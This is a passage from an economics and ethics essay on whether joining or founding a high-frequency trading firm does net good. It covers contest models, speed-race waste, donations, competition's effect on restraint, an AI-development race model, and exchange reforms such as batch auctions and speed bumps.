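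Speed relative to other firms explains some of their success. Baron and colleagues ranked firms by how quickly they reacted to incoming orders, and found that the faster firms earned more, especially if they were aggressive. The fastest firms might also have had the best engineers or forecasts, so this correlation alone doesn't show that speed was responsible. *Risk and return in high-frequency trading*, by Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, provides better evidence. It found that firms performed better after they upgraded their connections at the exchange and so moved up the ranking, which necessarily pushed other firms down.

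New firms in the E-mini earned substantially less than incumbents and were more likely to leave. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, a later version of the research, reports the same pattern over five years. It adds that entrants were typically slower and that the industry didn't become less concentrated.

Someone who starts a trading firm to displace the incumbents will therefore probably fail, and her spending on equipment will have added to the waste. Joining an existing firm looks more promising. If the trader at the bank moves a middling firm up the speed ranking, it will probably take money from its rivals, though in the lottery model, helping a weaker firm catch up also increases total spending. Joining the leader would avoid that increase but strengthen a firm she may have wanted to displace.

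The averages may understate how well an unusually able founder would do. Today's incumbents were all entrants once, and some must have been better than the firms they replaced. An altruistic founder might also accept losses for longer than the firms in these data did, although she would still have to pay for engineers and links. The trading records don't include anyone's motives, so they can't show whether such a founder would last longer or trade differently.

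The daily figures also don't show how much of the revenue was profit, because they are from before firms paid for most of their staff and computers. A firm that took in $74,000 a day might have kept most of it or spent nearly all of it on staying fast.

### Whether competition shrinks the industry

If competition reduced the profits, the race might eventually become too small to worry about. Rick Bookstaber, a specialist in financial risk, predicted in April 2009 that high-frequency trading would not last much longer. He thought the strategy had limited capacity because fast traders earn money by taking the other side of trades that other people want to make. If there are too many fast traders, they start needing someone to take the other side of their own trades.

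His other reason was the arms race. He recalled that financial firms had together spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a new Intel chip to save perhaps ten milliseconds per trade. A newer chip was already out, so they would all have to pay again. He expected the very best firms to survive and many others to fail.

For a few years he seemed to be right. The Week reports that the industry's profits fell from almost $5 billion in 2009 to just over $1 billion in 2012. But quieter markets may explain much of that fall. Trading volume was also falling, and Bookstaber himself had noted that high-frequency trading does best when markets are volatile, as they were in 2008. In the E-mini, Baron and his co-authors found no decline in firms' revenue between 2010 and 2012 after adjusting for volatility and the amount that other people traded.

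The firms that trade this way have since become far larger. In 2024, Jane Street had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion, and Citadel Securities, one of the largest American market makers, had about $9.7 billion. Comparing these revenues directly with the profits of 2009 would exaggerate the growth. Jump's average pay in Britain rose by more than half in 2025, which doesn't suggest a business in decline.

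Most of this revenue can't have come from races over out-of-date share prices. Aquilina and colleagues put the worldwide prize in those races at about $5 billion a year. Even if Jane Street and Citadel Securities had won every race, that would be only about a sixth of their combined revenue. Races in futures, options and currencies would add something, and the prize may have grown since 2015. But Jane Street also makes markets in bonds and exchange-traded funds, and Citadel Securities handles a large share of the orders from small American investors. The two firms' combined revenue was also about as much as Headlands Tech's estimate for all high-frequency firms in most years, which suggests that much of their business is something other than high-frequency trading.

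Bookstaber was therefore wrong about the firms, but we can't tell from their growth whether he was also wrong about the race to be fastest. The profit from speed could have shrunk while the firms expanded into other kinds of trading, and their accounts don't usually report the two separately.

The growth makes it less plausible that entrants could limit a firm's spending by draining its revenue. If an entrant took a few million dollars a year from a firm with $20 billion in revenue from many kinds of trading, the firm could easily pay for its next microwave link with its other revenue.

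### Contests in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the prize and the cost of effort, then measure exactly how much people spend. In a typical experiment, which follows Tullock's model, each participant receives some money and can use it to buy tickets in a lottery for a prize. Participants keep whatever they don't spend.

*A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2015) found that overspending was very common in contest experiments. In an earlier review of 30 experiments, Sheremeta found that the median excess over the equilibrium prediction was 72%. At that rate, two equal contestants would together spend 86% of the prize's value instead of 50%, and three would spend more than the prize was worth.

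Lim, Matros and Turocy (2014), in *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, compared contests with two, four and nine people. In equilibrium, each person should spend 25% of the prize's value in a group of two but only about 10% in a group of nine. People in the larger groups didn't cut back that much. Total spending rose with group size, as the theory predicts, but so did the excess over the prediction. One explanation is that people make mistakes, and when the best choice is to spend very little, most mistakes involve spending too much.

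Trading firms probably don't overspend this badly. The experiments last an hour or two and the stakes are small, so some participants may pay extra for the fun of winning. The experimenter also fixes the size of the group, and nobody goes bankrupt or leaves. A firm that spent 72% too much on speed every year would soon go bankrupt or have to leave the industry.

Participants in these experiments normally keep their winnings, so the results don't show how someone would compete if she planned to give the money away. She might care less about winning for its own sake, or spend more because she thinks the prize will save lives. If trading firms make even a milder version of the participants' mistake, a new competitor adds more waste than the lottery formula predicts. The difference would be largest in a crowded race, where the formula predicts that one more firm adds almost no waste.

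## When it matters who wins

The harm a contest does can depend on who wins as well as on how much the contestants waste. Suppose two companies compete for the right to log a forest. One would replant the hillside, while the other would leave it bare, and the village below would then flood every few years. The flooding is winner-dependent harm, but the noise of the chainsaws isn't, because the villagers will hear it either way. An entrant that adds to the waste can still do good overall if it does much less harm than the firms it beats.

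### How much less harmful the entrant must be

Take the lottery contest again, with a prize worth 1 and three firms whose costs are all 1. Suppose outsiders lose H whenever Ash or Birch wins and a smaller amount, h, whenever Cedar wins. Before Cedar enters, outsiders always lose H. Afterwards, Cedar wins a third of the time, so their average loss falls by (H − h)/3. But waste rises from half the prize to two-thirds, an increase of 1/6. Entry therefore helps only if

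(H − h)/3 > 1/6,

which means that H − h must be more than half the prize. If the prize is $10 million, Cedar must do over $5 million less harm than Ash or Birch each time it wins. If an incumbent's win costs outsiders less than $5 million, even a completely harmless entrant makes things worse.

The requirement is easier to meet in a crowded race, where one more firm adds less waste. With n equal incumbents, H − h must exceed 1/n of the prize, or one sixth if there are six incumbents. If Cedar eventually pushes out a firm like itself, waste returns to its old level and even a small reduction in harm is a net improvement from then on, but the years of overlap still add waste. When Elm displaced an incumbent after three years, the overlap wasted 0.55 of a year's prize. If Elm's wins did 0.3 less harm than its rivals', it would take a little over six years from its arrival to make up for that.

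In latency arbitrage, H and h are almost the same. The market maker that offers shares at an out-of-date price loses $80 whether Ash or Cedar buys them, and it widens its spread by the same amount afterwards. Cedar can't prevent the loss by winning the race and then declining to trade, because Birch would buy the shares a few microseconds later.

Restraint could matter more in electronic front-running. If only one firm has noticed a large investor's order and doesn't trade ahead of it, the investor avoids the whole cost of being front-run. But if three firms have noticed, one firm's refusal probably saves the investor nothing. A scrupulous firm therefore does the most good where it has few rivals, which is probably also where front-running is most tempting.

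The winner matters far more in some other industries. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) cites a study of American nursing homes by Gupta and colleagues, which found that when private equity firms owned a home, the short-term death rate of its Medicare patients was 10% higher. That came to about 20,150 additional deaths over 12 years. Someone who outbid a private equity firm for a nursing home and ran it as before could do a lot of good. Dewatripont and Tirole remark that it may be more moral to enter an immoral industry where one can make a difference than to enter an ethical one. But someone who wins a race for out-of-date quotes hardly changes what happens to investors, so any difference she makes comes mostly from what she does with the money.

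### Contestants who care who else wins

Ash and Birch care only about their own profit. In some contests, competitors also suffer when a particular rival wins, which changes how hard they try. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) starts with the case of Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 it received $700 million in American aid, half of it for dismantling them, and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukraine's debts.

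In their model, a seller has one object, and each buyer has a value for it and a list of what it would lose if each of the others got it. A buyer who stays away suffers these losses anyway, because it can't "escape to the moon". Suppose the object is a patent, with these invented figures:

| Firm that gets the patent | Its gain | Loss to each of the other two | Total effect on the three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
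| Ash | $10 million | $6 million | −$2 million |
| Birch | $7 million | $1 million | +$5 million |
| Cedar | $3 million | $2 million | −$1 million |

The seller makes the most money by warning each firm that if it refuses to take part, the patent will go to the rival it fears most. Birch pays $13 million, which is $7 million for the patent and $6 million to keep it from Ash. Cedar also fears Ash and pays $5 million for Birch to win, and Ash pays $1 million to keep the patent from Cedar. The seller collects $19 million for a patent that is worth at most $10 million to anybody. If every sale did more harm than good, the seller would keep the patent and charge each firm for doing so, much as Ukraine did.

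The patent goes to the firm whose ownership is best for the three together, but only because the firms that would suffer can pay. The investors who lose from latency arbitrage have no part in deciding who wins. The result also requires the seller to know how much harm each buyer would do. When only the buyers know this, Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller has to go by the average harm, because the harm a buyer would do to others doesn't reduce what that buyer will pay. The seller may then sell to a very harmful buyer when not selling would have been better. A race for speed has the same weakness, since being fast doesn't indicate that a firm is harmless.

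A moderate contestant may also have too little reason to compete. Klose and Kovenock (2012), in *Extremism Drives Out Moderation*, study all-pay auctions in which each contestant cares which of the others wins. For example, three groups might lobby over a law, with a radical on each side and a centrist between them. Each group gets 1 if its own proposal passes. A radical gets 0.5 if the centrist's proposal passes and 0.25 if the opposite radical's does, while the centrist gets 0.5 if either radical's proposal passes.

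A radical would spend up to 0.75 to beat the other radical. The centrist gains only 0.5 by beating either radical, so outspending two groups that might each spend up to 0.75 isn't worthwhile. The centrist spends nothing, and one of the radicals always wins, even though the centrist's proposal would give the three groups the highest total. Adding more centrists doesn't help, because each faces the same choice.

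With a lottery in place of the auction, the centrist does take part and wins 20% of the time, and total spending falls from 0.75 to 0.40. Klose and Kovenock also note that a centrist may join an all-pay auction if its cost of effort is low enough, which with these numbers means below two-thirds of the radicals'.

Trading firms probably don't mind much which rival beats them, so this result fits lobbying over the rules of trading better than trading itself. The centrist stays out because it would find either radical tolerable. A reformer who thinks the incumbents are a disaster has as much reason to fight as a radical, and she will spend accordingly. But even someone who will suffer from the outcome can do best by staying out, as *Strategic nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) shows for some buyers in an auction.

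### An entrant that gives its winnings away

If winners differ mainly in what they do with the money, one can ask how useful an entrant's donations must be to make up for the waste it adds. With three equal firms, Cedar's profit is 1/9 of the prize. Suppose it gives half of this away, and each donated dollar does m times as much good as a dollar that a trading firm keeps. Giving away 1/18 of the prize then adds (m − 1)/18 to the good that the money does. Cedar's entry adds 1/6 of the prize to the waste, so it breaks even when

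(m − 1)/18 = 1/6,

which gives m = 4. With six incumbents, m needs to be only about 3.3. If Cedar displaces an equal firm, anything above 1 is enough once that firm has gone.

If the firms' engineers and equipment would otherwise have produced benefits worth three times what the firms pay for them, the extra waste is three times as large and m must be at least 10.

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* suggests that good charities easily clear either threshold. Its baseline is giving $1 to a random American. A dollar to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, does at least 20 times as much good. The recipients are about 100 times poorer, but 80,000 Hours uses 20 in case making rich countries richer has wider benefits. It puts the Against Malaria Foundation at 80, based on a 2016 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Cedar would break even by giving away 8% of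 its profit at a multiplier of 20, or 2% at a multiplier of 80.

These multipliers could be several times too high without changing the answer for the malaria charity. The donor also has to keep giving, and 80,000 Hours warns that working among unethical people may make someone less likely to act morally. But if giving 2% is enough to break even, a donor who plans to give half can break her promise for most of her career and still do more good than harm.

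### Whose money the donor wins

Robert Wiblin argues in the 80,000 Hours post on ruthless traders that a dollar taken from a rich trader also matters less than one taken from a random American. He estimates that someone doing latency arbitrage is more than 80% likely to be competing against a person in the richest 0.1% of the world. By one estimate that tries to include hidden wealth, the competitor is among the richest 1 in 100,000 people 30% of the time.

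The data behind this are less extreme. In the United States in 2007, the richest 1% owned 38.3% of shares and the richest 10% owned 81%, counting shares held through pension funds. Wiblin reaches higher figures by including the rest of the world and assuming that people whose money is actively traded are richer than shareholders in general. But pension funds also trade, and market makers recover their losses from everyone who pays the spread.

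But investors would pay that wider spread whoever won. Cedar's entry instead reduces what Ash and Birch earn, and the people who own and work for trading firms are mostly rich. Wiblin's argument is therefore a better defence of one more entrant than of the industry. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to Ash's owners as to a random American, donating it to the malaria charity does 800 times as much good as leaving it with them. This doesn't offset costs that fall on other people, such as patients who miss out on medical equipment that an engineer would otherwise have designed.

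Wiblin makes an exception for work that increases the chance of financial crises, such as near-fraudulent lending, or taking risks that the government will have to cover because the firm is too big to fail. He would much rather people doing such work left finance and stopped donating.

### Harm per worker

80,000 Hours also compares donations with the harm that one person in finance does. If someone who earns $200,000 a year gives $50,000 to the malaria charity, that is worth as much as giving $4 million to random Americans, or saving about seven lives. By a rough estimate, finance workers harm the American economy by 30% of their pay, or around $70,000 a year each. For jobs that make a financial crisis more likely, 80,000 Hours estimated the harm at $42,000. The donation's $4 million value is more than 50 times either figure.

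The 30% estimate is for finance as a whole, and 80,000 Hours thinks it is more likely to be too high than too low, partly because it doesn't fully account for replaceability. For a trading race, though, it may well be too low. Hudson River Trading spent £820,000 per head on pay in Britain and £2.4 million per head on equipment. If a recruit adds a quarter to a half of one worker's effort and a matching share of equipment, she adds £0.8 million to £1.6 million a year to the cost of the race, which is one to two times her pay.

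Those figures are probably too high, because some of the equipment is for research rather than speed. Even with those figures, if she gave half her pay to the malaria charity, the good would be 20 to 40 times the added cost (ignoring tax), or five to ten times if she gave it to GiveDirectly. The case for donating holds even with a much more pessimistic estimate of the harm, but by a smaller margin than 80,000 Hours suggests.

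In the earlier essay *Show me the harm* (2013), 80,000 Hours calculated that someone who earned the average $500,000 at the investment bank Goldman Sachs and gave half to the malaria charity would save about 100 lives a year. She would have to cause about 100 deaths a year to cancel out that good. If all 32,000 employees did as much harm, Goldman would be killing 3.2 million people a year, about 5% of all deaths worldwide.

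The figure of 100 lives is based on a cost of $2,500 per life saved. By the later estimate, saving a life costs about $7,000, so the same donation saves 35 people. Goldman would then have to cause 1.1 million deaths a year, or 2% of the world's total, which is still very hard to believe.

A bigger problem is that dividing Goldman's total harm by its 32,000 employees gives an average that may not describe any actual employee. If 1% of the staff did 90% of the harm, each of them would do 90 times the average. 80,000 Hours accepts in its later article that some bank executives who oversaw bad lending before the financial crisis probably did more harm than their donations could have offset. The average salary is similarly misleading because a few very high earners raise it. The best-paid jobs may also be among the most harmful, in which case neither average describes the harm a recruit would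 do or the salary they would earn.

80,000 Hours treated the average as an upper limit, reasoning that bankers take the best opportunities first and each new one does less than the last. It acknowledged in a footnote that the opposite could be true if the latest recruits are the ones making desperate attempts at more profit. In the lottery contest, whether the average is an upper limit depends on the number of firms. Six equal firms spend an average of 0.14 each, and the sixth adds only 0.03 to the total. But two firms spend 0.25 each, and the second adds the whole 0.50, because a firm with no rivals hardly needs to spend anything. The average is thus a reasonable upper limit when there are many firms, but far too low for someone who challenges a monopoly.

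### What the donor would have given elsewhere

All of these comparisons are between joining and doing nothing, but the trader at the bank would do something else if she turned the job down. Her donations count in favour of trading only to the extent that she gives more than she would have otherwise.

Suppose Cedar's founder competes for a $10 million prize. Her firm makes $1.11 million and she gives away $556,000, while the waste rises by $1.67 million. In another business she would have given $500,000, so choosing trading adds only $56,000 to her donations. At a multiplier of 80, this extra money does about $4.4 million more good than if the firm had kept it, which outweighs the added waste. At 20 it does only $1.1 million more good, and she should have chosen the other business. If that business also benefits its customers, the case for trading is weaker.

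People who can get jobs at the best trading firms can often earn as much elsewhere. 80,000 Hours says that founding a technology company brings similar expected earnings, though with more risk, and may do more good directly. It also thinks that many important causes are short of people rather than money. In London in 2025, OpenAI paid more per head than Jane Street. Someone who could earn as much outside the race donates no more by joining it, so her entry does nothing to offset the waste.

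### Helping particular people to win

Anyone who helps others compete faces a similar question. In *Cognito Mentoring and zero-sum competition*, Jonah Sinick of the advice service Cognito Mentoring responds to a reader who pointed out that if a student takes an economics degree to impress employers, other graduates look less impressive. Sinick acknowledges the tension and gives several replies.

One objection is that almost any help has a zero-sum side. Someone who recovers from depression may get a job that another applicant would have had, but that is no reason to leave people depressed. Recovery, however, is valuable in itself, unlike a faster link to Chicago.

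Another reply is that if free public advice teaches every applicant how to write a good application, employers can see more easily who would be good at the job. Trading has no obvious equivalent. If a firm published its cheapest method of gaining speed, its rivals could use it too, but investors have no use for knowing which firm is really the fastest.

Sinick also says that the service's research on such competitions is mostly about how to do well in them while giving up less. For example, it studied what colleges want from applicants' hobbies so that students could choose activities that taught them something or helped others, without hurting their chances of admission. This is a good reason to help, because the benefit doesn't depend on who wins.

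A reader suggested a simpler defence, that the service's students will probably do more good than the people they beat. If a college has a fixed number of places and the advice doesn't make anyone work harder, even a slightly better winner is an improvement. But if rival students respond with more tutoring, the winner has to be better by enough to outweigh the extra effort, just as Cedar does. Someone who publishes advice for everyone also can't choose whom it helps.

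### What restraint costs the entrant

A firm may have to spend more to win less harmfully. A careful trading firm might test its software for longer before using it, or turn down profitable trades that hurt its clients. Suppose this raises Cedar's cost from 1 to 1.5 while Ash and Birch stay at 1. Cedar then wins only one time in seven, and its entry raises waste from 0.50 to 0.61. Entry helps only if (H − h)/7 is more than 0.11, so H − h must exceed 0.79. If an incumbent's win does harm equal to the whole prize, Cedar's win must do less than about 0.21.

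If c is Cedar's cost, the difference in harm must in general exceed

(5c − 2)/(4 + 2c).

| Cedar's cost per unit | Cedar's chance of winning | Difference in harm needed (share of the prize) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 43% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 0.79 |

An entrant with lower costs than its rivals can improve matters even if it is only slightly less harmful than they are. An entrant whose scruples raise its costs has to be much less harmful, because it seldom wins. In an all-pay auction against two equal incumbents, a firm with even slightly higher costs than theirs never wins.

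Restraint also leaves Cedar less to donate. When its cost rises from 1 to 1.5, its profit falls by about four-fifths, from 0.11 of the prize to 0.02. If it also has to pay 0.1 a year for equipment, it loses money and can't stay in the industry for long without outside support.

### Whether competition wears restraint down

The economist Andrei Shleifer argues that people often blame greed for misconduct that competition has caused. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) gives the example of a factory owner who would rather not employ children. If a rival hires them and cuts its prices, the owner must do the same or earn less. Even if he can afford to refuse, he is now poorer, and Shleifer assumes that people give up less money for their principles when they are poorer, just as they spend less on most other things. He makes the same argument about firms that bribe customs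 officials to avoid tariffs and companies that exaggerate their earnings to raise money more cheaply.

Appeals to conscience therefore work best on firms with profits to spare. Protesters could persuade Nike to avoid child labour because people pay extra for its name, but a subcontractor with no such advantage would go out of business if it did the same. Shleifer is more hopeful about the long run because competition makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct.

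By this reasoning, the large trading firms can afford restraint better than new firms trying to displace them, because new firms tend to earn less. An altruistic founder would be trying to behave better than her rivals with less money.

Dewatripont and Tirole reach a different conclusion, which depends on whether firms can change their prices. Suppose patients prefer a doctor who prescribes opioids freely and would pay $20 more per visit to see one. A careful doctor can keep her patients by charging $20 less. She will do this if avoiding the harm is worth more than $20 a visit to her. When more doctors open practices nearby, she would lose more patients by being careful at the old price, but she also earns less from each one. These effects cancel out, so being careful still costs her $20 a visit.

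If an insurer fixes the fee, a doctor can't make up for stricter prescribing by charging her patients less. Competition then lowers her standards, because she can attract patients only by prescribing more freely. When customers value good conduct, however, competition under fixed prices improves standards.

Even with flexible prices, the most scrupulous firms can struggle to compete. If competition has already pushed the fee close to the doctor's costs, she can't cut it by another $20 without losing money. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition is intense and customers reward misconduct, a single profit-seeking firm can lower the standards of a whole market of non-profits nearly to its own. *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) goes further, arguing that competition helps less ethical suppliers push out highly ethical ones.

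Shleifer's owner gives up his principles because he is poorer, while the doctor cares as much about each patient as before. Which is more realistic probably varies from person to person, and experiments give some support to both sides. In one that Dewatripont and Tirole describe, people chose between €10 and saving a mouse's life. Many more took the money when the mouse would survive only if all eight people in a group turned the money down. In another, sellers could make a product in a clean but expensive way, and more competition didn't make them care less about the people pollution would hurt.

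A race over an out-of-date quote is closest to the case of fixed prices, because a careful firm that arrives late can't make up for it by offering the exchange a better price. Market makers set their own prices, so restraint should last longer in market making.

Customers can reward restraint only if they can see it. *Do market forces erode moral actions?* (Baland and Ferroni, 2026) changes the model so that customers know an industry's average conduct but not each firm's. If ten firms share a reputation, one that improves its conduct pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of the reward. More competition then lowers standards when customers care about them. It raises standards when customers prefer misconduct, because each firm also gets only a tenth of the benefit of behaving badly. An investor on an exchange usually doesn't know which firm was on the other side of a trade, so a trading firm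 would gain little from behaving better than its competitors.

### When the contestants trade caution for speed

In some races, each competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams racing to build a very powerful AI, though they say the model applies to other technology races. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

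How much a team minds losing depends on its *enmity*, e. At e = 0, a team is just as happy if a rival succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

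s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety of a half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With three teams the risk is 67%, and with five it is 80%. If capability matters more, teams gain less by reducing safety. With µ = 5, up to five teams can race in complete safety.

Adding teams to the race can make it less dangerous. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when µ = 5.

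Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same attitude to risk, so they don't ask whether an unusually careful team should enter. If a team that takes every precaution, whatever the others do, joins their example with two rivals and a 50% risk, it wins about 4% of the time. The other two lower their safety from 0.50 to 0.48 because they now have another team to beat. The risk of disaster stays at almost exactly 50%, so the careful team does practically no good, though it does far less damage than an ordinary third team would.

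A careful entrant would do a lot of good if it were much more capable than its rivals. With a capability above 2, it could take every precaution and still be certain to beat a rival that took none. Being careful helps mainly when the entrant is also far ahead, and the same is true for an entrant whose costs are very low.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since this usually makes the race safer. A careful person who joins an existing team avoids adding another competitor, but she has to persuade her colleagues to be careful too.

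## Changing the rules from inside the industry

A firm that holds back in a race usually just loses to one that doesn't. If the rules change for every firm, nobody has to lose races to behave better, so someone who joined the industry might do the most good by helping to change the rules. Economists have worked out rules that would remove most of the reward for being first. Several exchanges have tried or proposed something similar, and trading firms have publicly supported or opposed these changes.

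### The same race under different rules

Suppose Ash's order arrives ten microseconds before the market maker's cancellation in the race over shares offered at $100.02 but now worth $100.10. On an ordinary exchange, Ash makes $80.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then carries out all the trades together at a single price. If the Chicago price jumps in the middle of the interval, the market maker has plenty of time to cancel. If it doesn't cancel, Ash and Birch have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up to about $100.10 and leaves neither of them a profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that when bids tie at the auction price, the exchange divides the shares in proportion to the size of the orders, so arriving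 early doesn't help.

Speed still matters when the news comes just before an interval ends. *Libra* (2019), which discusses ways of making exchanges fairer, gives a formula for this. If one trader is slower than another by d, and the interval lasts L, the two land in the same batch with probability

(L − d)/L.

With a lead of ten microseconds and an interval of a tenth of a second, Ash gets into an earlier batch than the cancellation only once in 10,000 races, so its lead is worth less than a cent per race instead of $80. Short intervals work much less well. If Ash's lead were one millisecond and the interval two milliseconds, Ash would get into an earlier batch in half of the races.

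Mala is right that batch auctions wouldn't close the price gap between Chicago and New York. News would still take as long to travel, and trades in New York would then have to wait for the next auction. The auctions would mostly change who gets the money, because the New York market maker could update its offer before anyone traded against it.

A *speed bump* is a deliberate delay before an exchange processes a message. The American exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This doesn't help the market maker in the example, since the cancellation is delayed as long as Ash's order. It helps with orders that IEX reprices, because IEX's own computers aren't delayed. When the fund's price changes on other exchanges, IEX can adjust those orders before it processes Ash's message.

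*Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) explains that an *asymmetric* speed bump delays only orders that would trade against existing offers. Cancellations are not delayed. In 2019 the exchange company Cboe proposed a four-millisecond delay of this kind for its EDGA exchange. Ash would have had to beat the market maker by more than four milliseconds, but the usual lead in London was 5 to 10 microseconds.

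But an exchange can't tell Ash's order from an ordinary investor's. Citadel Securities' *EDGA Asymmetric Speed Bump Proposal* (2019), a letter opposing the plan, gives the example of an investor who sends an order to sell 100 shares to each of three exchanges, all showing a buyer at $10.00. Two of the orders trade immediately. The market maker on EDGA sees those trades and lowers its price while the third order is still waiting, so the investor gets less for the last 100 shares. A batch auction running beside ordinary exchanges could have the same problem.

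### Why exchanges sell speed

*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) argues that an exchange without latency arbitrage would attract investors by saving them money, but that existing exchanges have good reason not to eliminate it.

Any American exchange can trade almost any listed share, and a regulation called Rule 611 stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best available elsewhere. An exchange that raises its trading fee therefore loses orders to its rivals. The average fee in 2015 was only a hundredth of a cent per share on each side of a trade.

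Exchanges can charge far more for speed. They sell fast data feeds and *colocation*, which means space for a trader's computers beside the exchange's own. Only Nasdaq can sell space beside Nasdaq's computers, and that space doesn't help a trader in a race on the New York Stock Exchange. Budish and his co-authors estimate that the three main exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from selling speed in 2015. Assuming 10% growth a year, they estimate $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

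Suppose the races in a market are worth $100 million a year, and six fast firms compete on three equal exchanges. In the model, the exchanges can earn at most $30 million of this by selling speed, or $10 million each, because a firm can move its quotes elsewhere if an exchange charges too much.

Now one of them switches to batch auctions. Market makers there no longer lose money to Ash and Birch, so they can offer narrower spreads, and all the trading moves to that exchange. It can then charge a trading fee and make more than $83 million a year. Then a second exchange copies it. Competition pushes the trading fee back to zero, and neither exchange can sell speed any more, so both make nothing.

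Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma* because each exchange would gain by switching alone, but all of them lose if they all switch. At a 5% interest rate, making $83 million for one year is worth about as much as making $4 million every year, which is less than the $10 million a year the exchange gave up. It would need a head start of roughly two and a half years to break even.

Regulators could provide that head start by banning imitation for a while, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medicines that companies can't patent. Budish and colleagues estimate that one or two years might be enough once they allow for complications such as the minimum price step. Regulators could also make it cheaper to start an exchange. IEX raised over $100 million before it got its licence.

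The model probably exaggerates how quickly trading would move. It assumes that orders always go to the exchange with the best price, which may soon be less true in the United States. A senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, expects Rule 611 to end in early 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). Brokers would still have a duty to look for good prices, but they could more easily ignore a small new exchange.

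Investors could fund a better exchange themselves, but the saving on each trade is so small that few would notice it. The firms and exchanges that share the proceeds of latency arbitrage, however, have billions at stake.

Selling speed can also drive people out of the market. Suppose an investor would gain $2 from a trade, but the trader on the other side has bought a data feed that lets it take $3 from her. She therefore doesn't trade, and the $2 gain is lost. *Arms Sales in Financial Markets* (Glode and Zhang, 2022) models a monopolist, such as an exchange or a data company, that sells such advantages. The monopolist has some reason to limit its sales, since an advantage is worthless with nobody left to trade against. But the paper finds that the most profitable level of sales can still leave too few people trading.

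### Exchanges that tried

Newcomers and small exchanges have made most of the attempts, as one would expect if large exchanges have more speed income to lose.

| Exchange | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| IEX | 350-microsecond delay for all incoming orders | Became a licensed exchange in 2016 and still uses the delay |
| Chicago Stock Exchange | Delay mainly for orders that trade against existing offers | Withdrawn in 2018 |
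| Cboe EDGA | Four-millisecond delay for orders that trade against existing offers | Rejected by the SEC in 2020 |
| Cboe BYX | Batch auctions beside continuous trading | Approved in 2021 |

Brad Katsuyama and other former traders at the Royal Bank of Canada founded IEX after finding that offers kept vanishing when they tried to buy. In 2020 the SEC let IEX introduce an order type that moves to a less exposed price when IEX's formula predicts that the market is about to change. Citadel Securities challenged the decision in court and lost in 2022.

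IEX has survived, but for most of its life it has handled only 2% to 3% of American share trading. Its delay prevents only some latency arbitrage, so its small share doesn't refute the prediction that a reformed exchange would win business. Budish and colleagues suggest that exchanges may even choose such partial reforms deliberately, since a small exchange that takes little business gives its rivals little reason to retaliate.

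IEX is still expanding. OCC (2026), the company that guarantees and settles American options trades, announced in October that it would serve a new IEX options exchange. IEX now also has a financial interest in selling data. Traders Magazine's *IEX Launches Revenue Share for Data Vendors* (2026) reports that IEX will share revenue with the companies that distribute its prices. An exchange can sell data without selling a head start, but if it depends on data income, it has less reason to want data to be cheap.

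The Chicago Stock Exchange came closest to a full solution. SEC staff approved a trial of its delay in October 2017, but the commissioners suspended the trial within days to review it themselves. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the plan.

Batch auctions have made more progress in Europe, where several exchanges run them alongside continuous trading. But they grew after the European Union limited trading on venues that don't display prices, so traders may have wanted an alternative to those venues more than an end to the speed race. No major exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024).

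### Which trading firms wanted reform

Most trading firms that took a public position opposed the delays. Their American lobby, the Principal Traders Group, told the SEC that the Chicago exchange's first plan would let some traders travel "350 microseconds back in time" (FIA 2016). When Cboe proposed its delay for EDGA, the group said it opposed artificial delays "of all kinds" and knew of no data showing that they helped investors (FIA 2019). The group's members include market makers, who could have used the extra four milliseconds to protect their quotes.

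In *‘Flash Boys’ Speed Bump for Futures Exchanges* (2019), Christina Qi of the high-frequency firm Domeyard dismissed delays in futures markets as a publicity stunt and expected the same firms to keep winning. In Europe, the lobby group FIA EPTA (2020) attacked the London estimates of what latency arbitrage costs for using old data and extrapolating from one exchange to the world. Both complaints are reasonable, but they don't show that the cost is small.

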